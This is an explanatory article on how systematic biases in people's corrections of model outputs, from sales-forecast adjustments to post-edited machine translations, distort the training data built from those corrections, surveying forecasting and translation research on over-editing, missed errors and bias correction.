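# Learning from human edits to model outputs when the edits are systematically biased

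## What does it mean for a correction to be biased?

Many AI systems produce first versions that people then correct, such as sales forecasts, translations, doctor's notes and emails. Developers reuse the corrections as training data, assuming that the corrected version is better than the original. It often is, but people also make mistakes when they correct, and some of these mistakes follow a pattern. People overshoot in one direction, leave errors uncorrected in another, and change things that were already right. A correction is biased when someone who knew the pattern could have predicted its error. A model trained on biased corrections can learn the pattern along with the improvements.

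Suppose a forecasting model predicts sales of 100 units for next month, and a planner changes the number to 140. Customers then buy 117. The planner was right that 100 was too low, but raised it by more than twice as much as needed. The edited forecast was off by 23 units, while the model's was off by 17.

| Term | Symbol | In the forecast | In a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | s | 100 | what the model wrote |
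| Edited version | h | 140 | what the person left after correcting it |
| Edit | h − s | +40 | the words inserted, deleted and replaced |
| Correct value | t | 117 | a text that a trusted independent judge accepts as right |
| Needed correction | t − s | +17 | the changes that would have made the draft right |

The edit minus the needed correction (40 − 17 = 23) equals the error left in the edited version, h − t. We can therefore always judge how good the final forecast is by how far the edit was from the needed correction.

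Forecasting researchers have worked with these quantities for decades. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) calls the statistical forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales a "triple", and measures the size of an edit relative to the draft, which is 40% in this example. It also sorts edits by outcome. The planner over-adjusted, while a change to 110 would have been an under-adjustment and a change to 90 an adjustment in the wrong direction.

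*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes the setting for large language models (LLMs) as a context, x, a response that the model generates from it, and the version the user keeps after any edits. The context is the information the model works from. For an email assistant, this is the user's short request, the existing document and perhaps the calendar. If the user changes nothing, the paper calls the result an "empty edit". An empty edit is still data, but it is ambiguous, because the draft may have been right or the user may not have read it closely.

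The size of a text edit is the share of words that the person changed. Its direction can be defined only along a chosen dimension, such as length or formality, and one edit can move along several at once. A text edit can also overshoot and fall short at the same time, whereas a numerical edit in the right direction can do only one or the other. For example, a reviewer may rewrite three good sentences and miss the wrong date in the fourth. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), a study of doctors' changes to AI-written notes, therefore breaks each edited note into "atomic edits", the smallest changes that each have a single intent.

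### What a wrong edit can contain

The 23 units of excess in the planner's forecast could have come from several places, and the right response depends on which.

Some of the error in a correction may be random noise. The planner might have typed 125 on another morning, given the same facts. A reviewer who usually catches wrong dates might miss one because the phone rings. JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component of measurement error that varies unpredictably when a measurement is repeated. Its expected value is generally assumed to be zero.

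Some of it may be systematic bias. Suppose the planner adds 40 units for every promotion although the computer's forecast already allows for promotions. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), reviewing the field in *Forecasting*, list this double counting among the known ways to spoil a forecast. An editor who deletes "probably" wherever it appears, including where the doubt was real, makes a similar error in text. The JCGM's vocabulary defines systematic error as error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner", so a bias need not be a fixed amount. If a planner overshoots by 5% on small upward changes, by 30% on large ones, and hardly at all on downward ones, the error varies a great deal but predictably. JCGM notes that a correction can compensate for a systematic error once it is known.

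The edit may also contain information that the model lacked. For example, the planner may have heard that a competitor's shop is closing, or a doctor may add a laboratory result that arrived after the model wrote its draft. Such an edit can be correct and still be a bad training example, because nothing in the model's input would have led it to the new content. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of edited notes in a collection of 30,000 patient encounters contain at least one addition or change that the model's inputs do not support.

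Finally, some edits reflect personal preference. If one doctor changes prose to bullet points and another does the reverse, neither is correcting an error, but a model trained on both edits will get contradictory instructions. Preference can also affect numbers, where it is harder to separate from bias. A planner who dreads empty shelves may enter 140 while expecting demand of 125. That may be a sensible amount to stock, but it is too high as a forecast, and the planner's forecast next month will be too high for the same reason.

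Variation between edits can reflect information as well as noise. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a coin game. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters state the probability of two heads. With no information, the right answer is 0.25. A forecaster who sees the first toss should answer 0 after a tail and 0.5 after a head. These answers vary with the outcome, so their variation reflects information. A forecaster who sees the first toss but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will answer 0 or 0.6. These answers are biased because they average 0.3 instead of 0.25. A third forecaster sees the results of two tosses but doesn't know that only one of them counts. This forecaster answers 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise. The answers average 0.25, so they are unbiased, but their variance is 0.1875,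 three times that of the unbiased forecaster who sees only the first toss (0.0625). Only 0.0625 of the third forecaster's variance is related to the outcome, and the remaining 0.125 is noise.

Variation in people's edits is information if it tracks the correct value and noise if it doesn't, however much the edits differ from each other. Satopää and colleagues add that separating noise from bias is "difficult, arguably impossible" for a single event, but that an analyst can estimate how much of each there is across many events. Nobody can tell from that one month how the planner's 23 units divide up.

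An improvement in accuracy does not necessarily mean that bias has fallen. In the same work, Satopää and colleagues applied their model to a multi-year tournament of geopolitical forecasts, where organisers had tried training forecasters, putting them in teams and selecting talented ones. All three methods raised accuracy mainly by reducing noise, even though the training was aimed at removing biases.

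### Why more edits do not help

Collecting more edits reduces the effect of random error but not of bias. Suppose many planners independently edit the same draft, and each overshoots by 15 units on average, with random error that has a standard deviation of about 20 units. The random error in their average shrinks with the square root of the number of planners, to about 2 units for 100 planners and 0.2 units for 10,000. However many planners there are, the bias in their average is still 15 units.

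Research on AI oversight has run into the same limit. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), considers schemes that use human judges to check a model's claims. Asking the judges more often can compensate for noise in their answers, but if they are systematically wrong about a question, the scheme has to use different questions.

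*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) finds that a simple average of forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. But if the forecasters disagree because they know different things, averaging also dilutes that knowledge. In the planner's case, averaging with nine colleagues who have not heard that the competitor's shop is closing would remove most of the adjustment for the closure, which was the only justified part of the edit. This is a reason to remove the bias from each forecast before combining them, as *Partial Information Framework* (2015) proposes.

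Treating bias as noise can do harm. Companies hold spare inventory in proportion to how uncertain their forecasts are. *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and heavy-tailed forecast errors* (2026) points out that if the forecasts are consistently too high, a company overstocks twice, first because of the forecast itself and again because the company mistakes the consistent error for uncertainty and holds more spare inventory.

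### What there is to estimate

When the person's version and the model's version disagree, the natural question is which of them to believe. It is usually the wrong question. In the example the truth was 117, and neither 100 nor 140 was a good answer. The more useful quantity is the expected correct value given the draft, the edit and the context:

E[t | s, h, x]

The quantity to estimate is the average correct value among all cases with the same draft s, edited version h and context. (Knowing s and h is the same as knowing the draft and the edit.) The context can include the product, the season, whether a promotion is running, and who made the change. From here on, bias correction means estimating this average and using it in place of h.

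The model of Satopää and colleagues gives a simple version of the answer. Their formula concerns probability forecasts on a transformed scale, but the logic carries over to quantities. Subtract the average bias from the judgment, then pull what remains back toward the starting expectation, by an amount that depends on how much of the judgment's variation tracks the truth. If the draft is right on average and the errors follow a normal distribution, this becomes

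E[t | s, h] = s + k(h − s − b)

where b is the average bias and k is the share of the variance in edits that moves with the needed correction. With made-up values of b = 10 and k = 0.6, the planner's 140 turns into 100 + 0.6 × (40 − 10) = 118.

If b is zero, so that the planner is right on average, and half the variance in the edits is noise, the formula gives a needed correction of only +20 for an edit of +40, and only −20 for an edit of −40. Large edits are predictably too large in both directions, even though the planner favours neither. This is a selection effect, because the largest edits tend to be those where the random error happened to push the same way as the good reason. In the calibration plots in Satopää and colleagues' 2022 paper, which set forecasts against how often events happened, bias shifts the points up or down while noise rotates them. Error that depends on the size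 of an edit can therefore come from a habit of overreacting or from inconsistency. The distinction matters little for estimating t, but a lot for deciding whether to retrain the planner or ask a second one.

Text rarely has a single correct value to average. The closest equivalent is to ask how likely it is that the draft needed each change the person made, and how likely it is that each passage they left alone was right.

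### The three literatures involved

Forecast adjustment is the oldest of them and has the best data, because forecasts can later be checked against actual sales. Planners routinely change computer forecasts; about 45% reported doing so in a 1994 survey. The changes can help when planners have information that the computer lacks, but they also introduce systematic errors. For instance, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that upward adjustments in four supply-chain companies were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones. Some of this work is now being automated. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language-model agent to adjust forecasts and requires it to attach evidence to each revision.

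Researchers study how to use corrections to improve a model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that makes given target texts, here the edited versions, more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Here the edited version is preferred to the draft, which allows for the possibility that the person only partly fixed the problem. A third method trains the model to reduce how much people change its drafts. This is usually measured by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other.

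Each method relies on a different assumption about the edit, and the planner's correction violates all of them. Training the model to copy the edited version teaches it to output 140, which is 23 too high. Training it to prefer the edited version to the draft teaches it that 140 is better than 100, although 100 was closer. Treating the size of the edit as a measure of the draft's error penalizes the model for an error of 40 when the actual error was 17.

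The statistics of noisy labels deals with data in which some of the recorded labels are wrong. Its central tool is the transition matrix, which gives the probability that each true label is recorded as each possible label. An edited text fits this scheme if we treat the editor as labelling every word of the draft, marking a word wrong by changing it and right by keeping it. Jeong and colleagues observe that existing work on noisy preference data models only flipped comparisons, where someone has marked the worse of two texts as the better; edits can also be wrong in other ways.

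Even a rough table of these probabilities can change how we interpret the edits. If 50 words in a 1,000-word draft are wrong, a reviewer who fixes 70% of the wrong words and needlessly changes 4% of the right ones will fix 35 errors and alter 38 words that were fine. More than half of the changes are unnecessary, even though the reviewer leaves 96% of the right words alone. If the reviewer is also more careful when deleting than when adding, a single table will be inaccurate for both deletions and additions, so the probabilities must also depend on the edit's size and direction.

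## How do people's corrections of computer forecasts go wrong?

The most detailed evidence on how planners edit forecasts comes from four supply-chain companies based in Britain: a pharmaceutical company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. Fildes and colleagues collected 66,068 sets of data from them, each containing a draft forecast, the final forecast and actual sales, covering 1,536 products. Each forecast looked one period ahead, a month for the manufacturers and a week for the retailer. The companies' software produced the drafts by extrapolating past sales with simple statistical methods. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met to review the drafts alongside promotion plans, weather forecasts and customer news, and agreed on the final numbers.

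The companies changed over 12,000 drafts. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of theirs, and the retailer only 8% in one product group and 14% in another. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that the same retailer had four forecasters for more than 26,000 forecasts a week. Upward changes were larger than downward ones, with medians of 20% and 14% of the draft at the manufacturers and 33% and 27% at the retailer.

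An edit in the wrong direction always makes a forecast worse, so a basic test is whether sales were on the side of the computer's forecast that the planner expected. The table splits upward and downward edits into smaller and larger ones, using the median size for each direction, and shows how often planners undershot, overshot or moved the wrong way.

| Edits | Right direction, smaller edits | Right direction, larger edits | Undershot | Overshot | Wrong direction |
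|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% | 47% | 25% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% | 17% | 32% | 51% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% | 46% | 33% | 21% |

The manufacturers' smaller upward edits moved the forecast in the right direction only slightly more than half the time, and the retailer's did so less than half the time. In every group, larger edits were right more often than smaller ones, and downward edits were right more often than upward ones.

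The manufacturers chose the right forecasts to raise, but their planners raised them about twice as much as they should have. The median went from 9.8% below actual sales to 9.4% above. Their downward edits were close to ideal, taking the median from 14.0% too high to 2.2% too low. The retailer raised forecasts that needed no correction at the median, and they ended up 39.2% too high.

Fildes and colleagues expected edits to be optimistic in both directions, with upward edits too large and downward edits too small, and they conclude that this was the case. The evidence is much stronger for upward edits, since 66% of the forecasts that the manufacturers raised ended up too high. The most common result of a downward edit was that it didn't lower the forecast enough, but this happened only 46% of the time, which is close to an even split.

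### Larger edits help more and are more biased

In the 2009 journal version of the study, Fildes and colleagues report that larger edits tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. In the working paper, they also report that the bias in the edited forecasts grew with the size of the edit. Larger edits could leave more bias and still help more because the gain from an edit depends on how wrong the original forecast was as well as on how good the edit was.

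Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, use a ratio that makes this easier to see. They divide the edit by the needed correction, so that 1 is a perfect edit and a negative number is an edit in the wrong direction. The error left in the edited version, as a multiple of the draft's error, is then the distance between this ratio and 1:

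|t − h| / |t − s| = |1 − (h − s)/(t − s)|

An edit improves the forecast whenever the ratio is between 0 and 2, so a planner can make a correction almost twice as large as needed and still help. The planner who raised 100 to 140 when sales were 117 had a ratio of 2.35, so that edit made the forecast worse.

Here is a made-up example with one small edit and one large one, each with two equally likely outcomes:

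| | Small edit | Large edit |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 100 | 100 |
| Edited version | 104 | 140 |
| Actual sales | 95 or 107 | 115 or 135 |
| Average error of the draft | 6 | 25 |
| Average error of the edited version | 6 | 15 |
| Bias of the edited version | 3 too high | 15 too high |

The small edit goes the right way half the time and doesn't reduce the average error. The large edit has five times the bias, but it reduces the average error from 25 to 15 because the draft was so far off. Subtracting the bias would reduce the error to 10. A model that learned to copy edits like the large one would forecast better than the original model but still be 15 units too high on average.

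Fildes and Goodwin think that planners make large edits mostly when they have a good reason. A large edit is risky for the planner, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. Small edits are often tweaks, or hedges by planners who don't quite believe something they have heard.

This explanation depends on the planners' large edits resting on good information, and that isn't true everywhere. Petropoulos and colleagues analysed more than 18,000 edits by 50 managers at a multinational pharmaceutical company. Only 49% of the edits improved accuracy, and 25% were what the paper calls "big losses", edits that missed the needed correction by more than twice its size. The smaller half of the edits left the average error almost unchanged. The next quarter raised it by about 1%, and the largest quarter raised it by 7%. Size was therefore a sign of good information in three of the four British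 companies and, if anything, a warning sign in this one. (The two studies also measured size differently. Petropoulos and colleagues compared each edit with how much the product's statistical forecasts usually varied, and Fildes and colleagues compared it with the draft.)

### How much of the difference between upward and downward edits is real?

The manufacturers' upward edits raised the average percentage error from 29.1% to 39.6%, while their downward edits reduced it from 46.9% to 26.6%. Fildes and Goodwin calculated that if upward edits had been banned, editing would have improved accuracy by more than 20 percentage points instead of 3.6.

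Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, object that percentage errors are unfair to upward edits. The percentage error is the error divided by actual sales. Sales are usually low when an upward edit goes badly wrong, so an error of the same number of units becomes a larger percentage.

Measuring error as a percentage of sales makes wrongly raising a forecast look worse than wrongly lowering it by the same amount. Suppose one planner raises a forecast from 100 to 140 and sales come to 70, while another lowers a forecast from 100 to 60 and sales come to 130. Both increase the error from 30 units to 70, but the first planner's percentage error rises from 43% to 100%, and the second's from 23% to 54%. Percentages also make correct reductions look more helpful than correct increases of the same size. Raising 100 to 140 when sales are 140 removes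 an error of 29%, whereas lowering 100 to 60 when sales are 60 removes an error of 67%.

To avoid this, Davydenko and colleagues divided each error by the average error of the software's forecasts for the same product. They applied this "scaled error" and several other measures to edits from a consumer-goods company, leaving out the largest 1% of errors when averaging.

| Measure | Upward edits, draft → edited | Downward edits, draft → edited |
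|---|---|---|
| Average percentage error | 25.98 → 26.11 | 34.25 → 20.74 |
| Median percentage error | 20.13 → 17.00 | 16.87 → 14.96 |
| Average scaled error | 0.97 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.85 |

Upward edits look useless by the first measure and helpful by the other two. The paper recommends another measure, which divides the total error of the edited forecasts by that of the drafts for each product, then averages these ratios on a logarithmic scale. By that measure, upward edits reduced the error by about 12% and downward edits by about 20%. Downward edits still helped more, but the difference is much smaller than the average percentage error suggests.

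In the four-company data, manufacturers' upward edits reduced the median percentage error from 20.2% to 17.6%, so the average harm came largely from a minority of very bad edits. This undermines the claim that upward edits do harm on average, at least for manufacturers, and weakens the case for banning them. At the retailer, however, upward edits also doubled the median error, from 21.2% to 43.2%.

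The counts of edits that went in the wrong direction don't involve dividing by sales, so that problem doesn't affect them. Upward edits went the wrong way more often than downward ones at both the manufacturers and the retailer. This could happen through no fault of the planners if the computer forecasts were generally too high, but the forecasts they left alone were only 1.4% too high at the median, so this probably explains little of the difference.

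The link between an edit's size and its bias also holds with a different measure. When Fildes and colleagues reported the link, they measured edit size as a percentage of actual sales, which invites the same objection. Davydenko and colleagues used scaled errors from a second company and again found that the predictable part of the error grew with the size of the edit, for both upward and downward edits. It never exceeded the edit itself, so even the largest edits did not, on average, go in the wrong direction.

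### Why do planners make these errors?

Fildes and Goodwin mainly blame optimism for the bad upward edits. Planners estimate the effect of a promotion or price cut with help from colleagues in sales and marketing, who tend to be enthusiastic about it. The data don't support another explanation, that promotions worked but took a month longer than expected. If that were the cause, planners would rarely make two wrong-direction edits in a row. But 33% of the manufacturers' edits in the period after a wrong-direction edit also went the wrong way, which is about the usual rate, and for upward edits the figure was 43%.

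That is stronger evidence against timing than for optimism, which the researchers inferred from the pattern of errors. Optimism should also leave lowered forecasts too high, but in the second company that Davydenko and colleagues studied, they were too low on average. Overshooting in both directions looks more like overreaction, or like the selection effect by which the largest edits tend to contain the most random error. Optimism may still explain why upward edits are worse, but it can't be the only cause.

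People also see patterns in random variation. In the review meetings that Fildes and Goodwin observed, planners closely examined the latest movements in sales and had an explanation for nearly every one. Some companies fitted their statistical methods to only the last six months of data, which makes it hard for the software to distinguish a trend from a brief fluctuation. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, reviews laboratory studies in which people extrapolated from noise even when they had no outside information to justify a change. One of these studies found that people overreact to recent observations when the environment is stable and underreact when it is unstable.

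Feddersen also ran an experiment with online workers and Walmart sales data. Some participants saw how the software had built its forecast from a trend, weekly and yearly cycles, and special events. They made fewer harmful edits, and their edits varied less. This suggests people sometimes correct a forecast for things the forecast already includes. Giving participants control over the separate components, however, led to the worst edits of all.

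Some edits may have little to do with accuracy. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that planners make tiny changes to show that they are doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early and approve later ones unchanged once they are tired. This evidence is anecdotal, but if the consultant is right, a forecast may have gone unedited only because it came up late in the meeting.

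Another suspected cause is a large recent error, which Fildes and Goodwin (2024) list in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* among the things that prompt planners to edit. Petropoulos and colleagues expected planners to respond to a big loss by moving the next forecast in the direction that would have reduced the error. Instead, planners who had raised a forecast far too much tended to make another large upward edit the next month. By their count, 33% of the edits that followed a big loss led to another big loss, compared with 23% of other edits.

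The same paper tests several explanations for this persistence. If planners were waiting for a delayed event, the software's forecast should have missed badly when the event came, but its errors after two big losses in a row were smaller than usual. If planners expected luck to even out, an unusually large surprise should have come before the first big loss, and none did. A preference for holding too much stock would produce steady, moderate increases rather than rare, huge ones. The remaining explanation is that planners acted on unreliable information and ignored the evidence against it. The paper reaches this conclusion by elimination, because the data don't record what the planners had heard.

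Incentives influence forecasts, but they don't all bias them in the same direction. Fildes and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of American forecasters preferred to forecast too low, and a British one that found an even split. The pharmaceutical company in their own study preferred to forecast too high. In an earlier study of a multinational, 92% of forecasters thought office politics affected their forecasts. Incentives could explain a bias in either direction, so an analyst needs to know the particular company before attributing its bias to them.

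The retailer's results were terrible because its planners, like the one who dreads empty shelves, often entered the amount they wanted to stock and called it a forecast. Fildes and Goodwin acknowledge that comparing such a number with average demand is unfair to the planners. But the company had never defined what its "forecasts" meant, so other managers could easily mistake them for expected sales, and a model trained on them would treat them the same way.

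Experiments have since shown that people confuse the two even when the instructions are clear. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) describes earlier work in which participants were asked for the most likely demand and earned more for smaller errors. Their forecasts still shifted with the company's service level, which is the target probability of not running out of stock. In the new experiment, 313 people, over 85% of them experienced forecasters, saw a target of either 98.5% or 85%. The high target led to more over-forecasting during promotions. The researchers had expected people to be more restrained with perishable goods, which are costly to overstock, but found no convincing evidence that they were. This confusion is the best-established of the causes, because the experimenters varied the service level directly instead of inferring its effect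 from a pattern of errors.

Promotions also give planners a lot of information of doubtful value. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal argue in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects* that this information may distract planners from the average effect of past promotions, which is usually a better guide. It is less clear whether the resulting forecasts are too high or too low. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a field study in which planners' edits for promotions were often too large, and an experiment in which people's forecasts were too low for promotions and too high for normal periods.

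### Does the pattern hold for machine-learning forecasts?

The drafts in the four-company study were poor by current standards. For the retailer, repeating the last period's sales would have been more accurate than the software's forecasts. Some of the edits were probably attempts to repair bad drafts, and planners might behave differently with better ones. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues note in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting* that earlier research often compared people with fairly simple models, and that researchers have only recently turned to AI systems.

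*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) is the largest test so far. It examined 30 million AI-generated forecasts at a large European retailer, each for one product in one store on one day in 2019. Planners made large upward edits more often than large downward ones, and these upward edits were often inaccurate. Their large downward edits were generally more accurate. Overall, the planners did not improve on the AI's forecasts.

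*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in a common framework. Editing typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products, though results varied considerably between datasets. Upward edits were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward edits, especially large ones, typically improved them. The reanalysis found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information that the software lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead, so their edits may be a poor record of what they know.

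Downward edits have therefore improved accuracy more than upward ones across companies, countries and types of software. Large edits have been more helpful than small ones mainly when they were downward. A case study of a British pharmaceutical company that Feddersen summarises only partly fits this pattern. Large downward edits improved accuracy and upward edits reduced it on average, but small upward edits were the worst. Whether a large upward edit is better or worse than a small one seems to depend on the company.

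Planners also respond to whether a forecast comes from an AI. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was switching from a traditional forecasting model to an AI-based one. Planners sensibly lowered forecasts that had been running too high, raised those that had been running too low, and made smaller edits as the software improved. But in both the laboratory and the field, they reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from an AI. In the field, they also made significantly larger edits to AI forecasts overall. McKinley and colleagues suggest that people expect more of AI and are more disappointed when it fails.

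Planners in the newer study responded to the software's errors, whereas those studied by Petropoulos and colleagues did not learn from their last error. The results may differ because the planners in the older study had caused the big losses with their own edits. People may be quicker to correct a machine than to correct themselves, although neither study tested this directly.

*Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) found in a retail field experiment that people improved machine-learning forecasts most when the forecasts looked far ahead and uncertainty was low. They were least likely to help with short-range forecasts under high uncertainty. A planner's edits to forecasts of next season's orders could therefore be worth learning from even if their edits to forecasts of tomorrow's deliveries are not.

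These results make it risky to measure planners' bias once and assume it will stay the same. If a company retrains its model on edits and the drafts improve, planners will probably make smaller edits. If the company advertises the new version as AI, planners may react more strongly to the model's mistakes. In either case, a bias correction based on edits to the old drafts could be wrong for edits to the new ones.

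## How are corrections of machine-written text biased?

Researchers can't check text edits against a later outcome, as they can check a planner's judgment against sales figures, so they use other methods. Some ask independent experts to judge the draft and the edited version, some plant errors in a draft and see who corrects them, and others compare how people edit under different conditions. Most of this research is on translation, because correcting machine translations (post-editing) has been a paid job for years.

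*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) gives examples of three errors that recur when people correct machine translations from English into German.

| English | Draft | Edited version | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was a thick forest. | Es war ein dicker Wald. | Es handelte sich um einen dichten Wald. | Over-editing |
| There's even a software called cadnano… | Es gibt sogar eine Software namens Caboano… | Es gibt sogar eine Software namens Caboano… | An error of meaning survives |
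| I look at the chemistry of the ocean today. | Ich betrachte heute die Chemie des Ozeans. | Ich erforsche täglich die Chemie der Meere. | The draft's structure survives |

In the first sentence, the editor rightly replaced "dicker", which suggests a fat forest, with the word for a dense one, but also needlessly changed a plain "it was" to a stiffer phrase. In the second, the machine garbled the name of a program. The German reads well, so only someone comparing it closely with the English would notice the error.

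The third sentence is about today's ocean, but the draft treated "today" as the time of looking. The editor replaced the verb, the adverb and the noun but kept this misreading, so in the edited version the speaker studies the seas "daily". An edit can change most of the words in a sentence and still be anchored to the draft, so edit distance is a poor measure of anchoring.

Some edits are wrong through no fault of the editors. In another example, the draft used the masculine word for "artist" when the speaker was a woman, which the editors couldn't have known because they saw only the text.

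### How much editing is unnecessary?

Kreutzer and colleagues recruited ten native German speakers. Eight studied translation or interpreting, and two studied computational linguistics. Each worked through 300 machine-translated sentences from TED talks. They corrected the first 100, only marked the wrong words in the next 100, and chose between the two methods for the rest.

The participants left 3 sentences (0.29%) untouched when correcting, compared with 273 (26.20%) when marking. They changed more than twice as many words as they marked, and correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one.

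However, the corrections were more consistent than the markings. Agreement between participants was 0.542 for corrections and 0.201 for markings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When participants repeated a sentence, agreement with their own earlier work was 0.820 for corrections and 0.522 for markings. These figures are based on the share of words that people changed or marked in each sentence, so they measure agreement about how much was wrong, not about which words were wrong. Participants could also agree on corrections that were inaccurate.

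The gap between 0.29% and 26.20% is too large to ignore, but it doesn't measure over-editing exactly. Participants couldn't mark missing words or wrong word order, so some of the sentences they left unmarked did contain errors. Everyone corrected first and marked second, so they may have been more tired or more relaxed when they marked. Students may also edit more eagerly than experienced professionals. To save effort, the researchers had removed every draft that was identical to the reference, an existing human translation. Those drafts most clearly needed no editing, and keeping them would probably have raised the untouched share for both methods.

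The researchers then trained the translation model further on each kind of feedback. Both kinds raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 23.9 to 24.6. On METEOR, which penalizes different wording less, corrections did slightly better, with 44.7 against 44.2 for markings. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that corrections were the better training data but that over-editing hid this. A model trained on over-edited text moves away from the wording of the references, so its scores understate its quality.

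A small human evaluation gives this view some support. Three raters preferred the new translation to the original model's in 49.1% of cases after training on corrections, and in 43.0% after training on markings. But they judged the new translation at least as good as the original about equally often (65.2% and 64%). Nobody trained a model on the same corrections with the unnecessary changes removed, so the effect of over-editing itself has not been measured.

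Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, come closer to counting unnecessary edits directly. Two groups corrected French translations of scientific abstracts about natural language processing (NLP). One group was made up of NLP researchers, most of them native French speakers. The team encouraged them to edit the abstracts of their own papers. The other group was four translators and linguists, including students and teachers. The team then classified passages in the 24 abstracts that both groups had edited.

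| Passage in the draft | What the editor did | NLP researchers | Translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Corrected it | 255 | 194 |
| Wrong | Changed it, but it was still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Wrong | Left it alone | 68 | 131 |
| Right | Changed it harmlessly | 99 | 49 |
| Right | Made it wrong | 33 | 26 |

About 32% of the researchers' edits and 25% of the translators' edits changed passages that were already correct. Most of these changes did no harm, but between a quarter and a third introduced an error. These counts provide most of what a transition matrix for editors would need, except the number of correct passages that editors left alone. Without that number, we can't tell how likely an editor is to change a correct passage.

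### Do people edit machine drafts more than human ones?

Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, gave 15 professionals the same 99 lines of English to translate into Czech. Some lines had no draft, and the rest had drafts from one of 13 translation systems or a human translator. The editors knew that a draft might be human or machine-made, but not which. The similarity between a draft and its edited version, where 1 means identical, was 0.90 for the human drafts and averaged 0.75 for the machine drafts.

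This could simply mean that the human drafts were better. *Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024) has the data to test that explanation, because expert raters also marked the errors in every draft. The paper compares professional editors with LLMRefine, a method that used an early Gemini model to find and fix errors. The first column of figures below is derived from the raters' counts of error-free drafts.

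| Draft | Had an error | Changed by people | Changed by the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, human | 62% | 35% | 51% |
| English–German, best machine | 69% | 68% | 61% |
| English–German, average machine | 75% | 87% | 70% |
| Chinese–English, human | 61% | 47% | 19% |
| Chinese–English, best machine | 58% | 71% | 11% |
| Chinese–English, average machine | 74% | 86% | 35% |

In English–German, editors changed the best machine drafts almost twice as often as the human drafts, although raters scored the human drafts worse overall. The human drafts contained errors nearly as often as the best machine drafts, but the editors left many of those errors in. In Chinese–English, editors changed 71% of the best machine drafts but raters found errors in only 58%, so the editors changed at least 12% that the raters found nothing wrong with. People seem to under-edit human writing and, at least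 in some cases, over-edit machine writing.

Liu and colleagues suggest that editors overlook human errors because they are used to the patterns those errors follow, while the unfamiliar patterns in machine text make its errors stand out. The English–German results for the LLM editor fit this idea. The LLM reduced major errors in the human drafts by 27.8%, compared with 2.7% for the human editors. On the best machine drafts, the human editors reduced major errors by 4.3%, while the LLM increased them by 8.5%.

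How much editors change also depends on their role. In a second round, Zouhar and colleagues asked 17 reviewers to check translations and fix only true errors. Most of the texts had already been through one editor, but some were raw drafts. For one translation system, the similarity between the raw output and the corrected version was 0.92 when reviewers corrected it and 0.80 when first-round editors did. The reviewers also changed this output less than the raw human translation (0.87), even though they rated its errors as more severe. This was only one system and 99 lines, but it suggests that people edit machine text lightly when they expect someone else to have checked it, or when their instructions discourage optional changes.

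### Which errors do people miss?

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, planted 13 serious errors in machine translations into Italian and Dutch. Six professional translators working without assistance caught only 44% of them. All six dealt with an added passage, and five dealt with a title that was translated too literally. But all six left the same three of the four wrong acronyms unchanged, only one noticed that two numbers had been swapped, and three missed a deleted "not". The figures for individual errors are rough because only six people checked each one, but most of the errors that survived left the sentence fluent.

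Other translators, who saw highlights on words that might be wrong, caught 60–63% of the planted errors. Overall, the Italian translators edited more than twice as much with highlights as without, while the Dutch translators edited about a third less. How much people edit the same draft therefore depends partly on the editing software.

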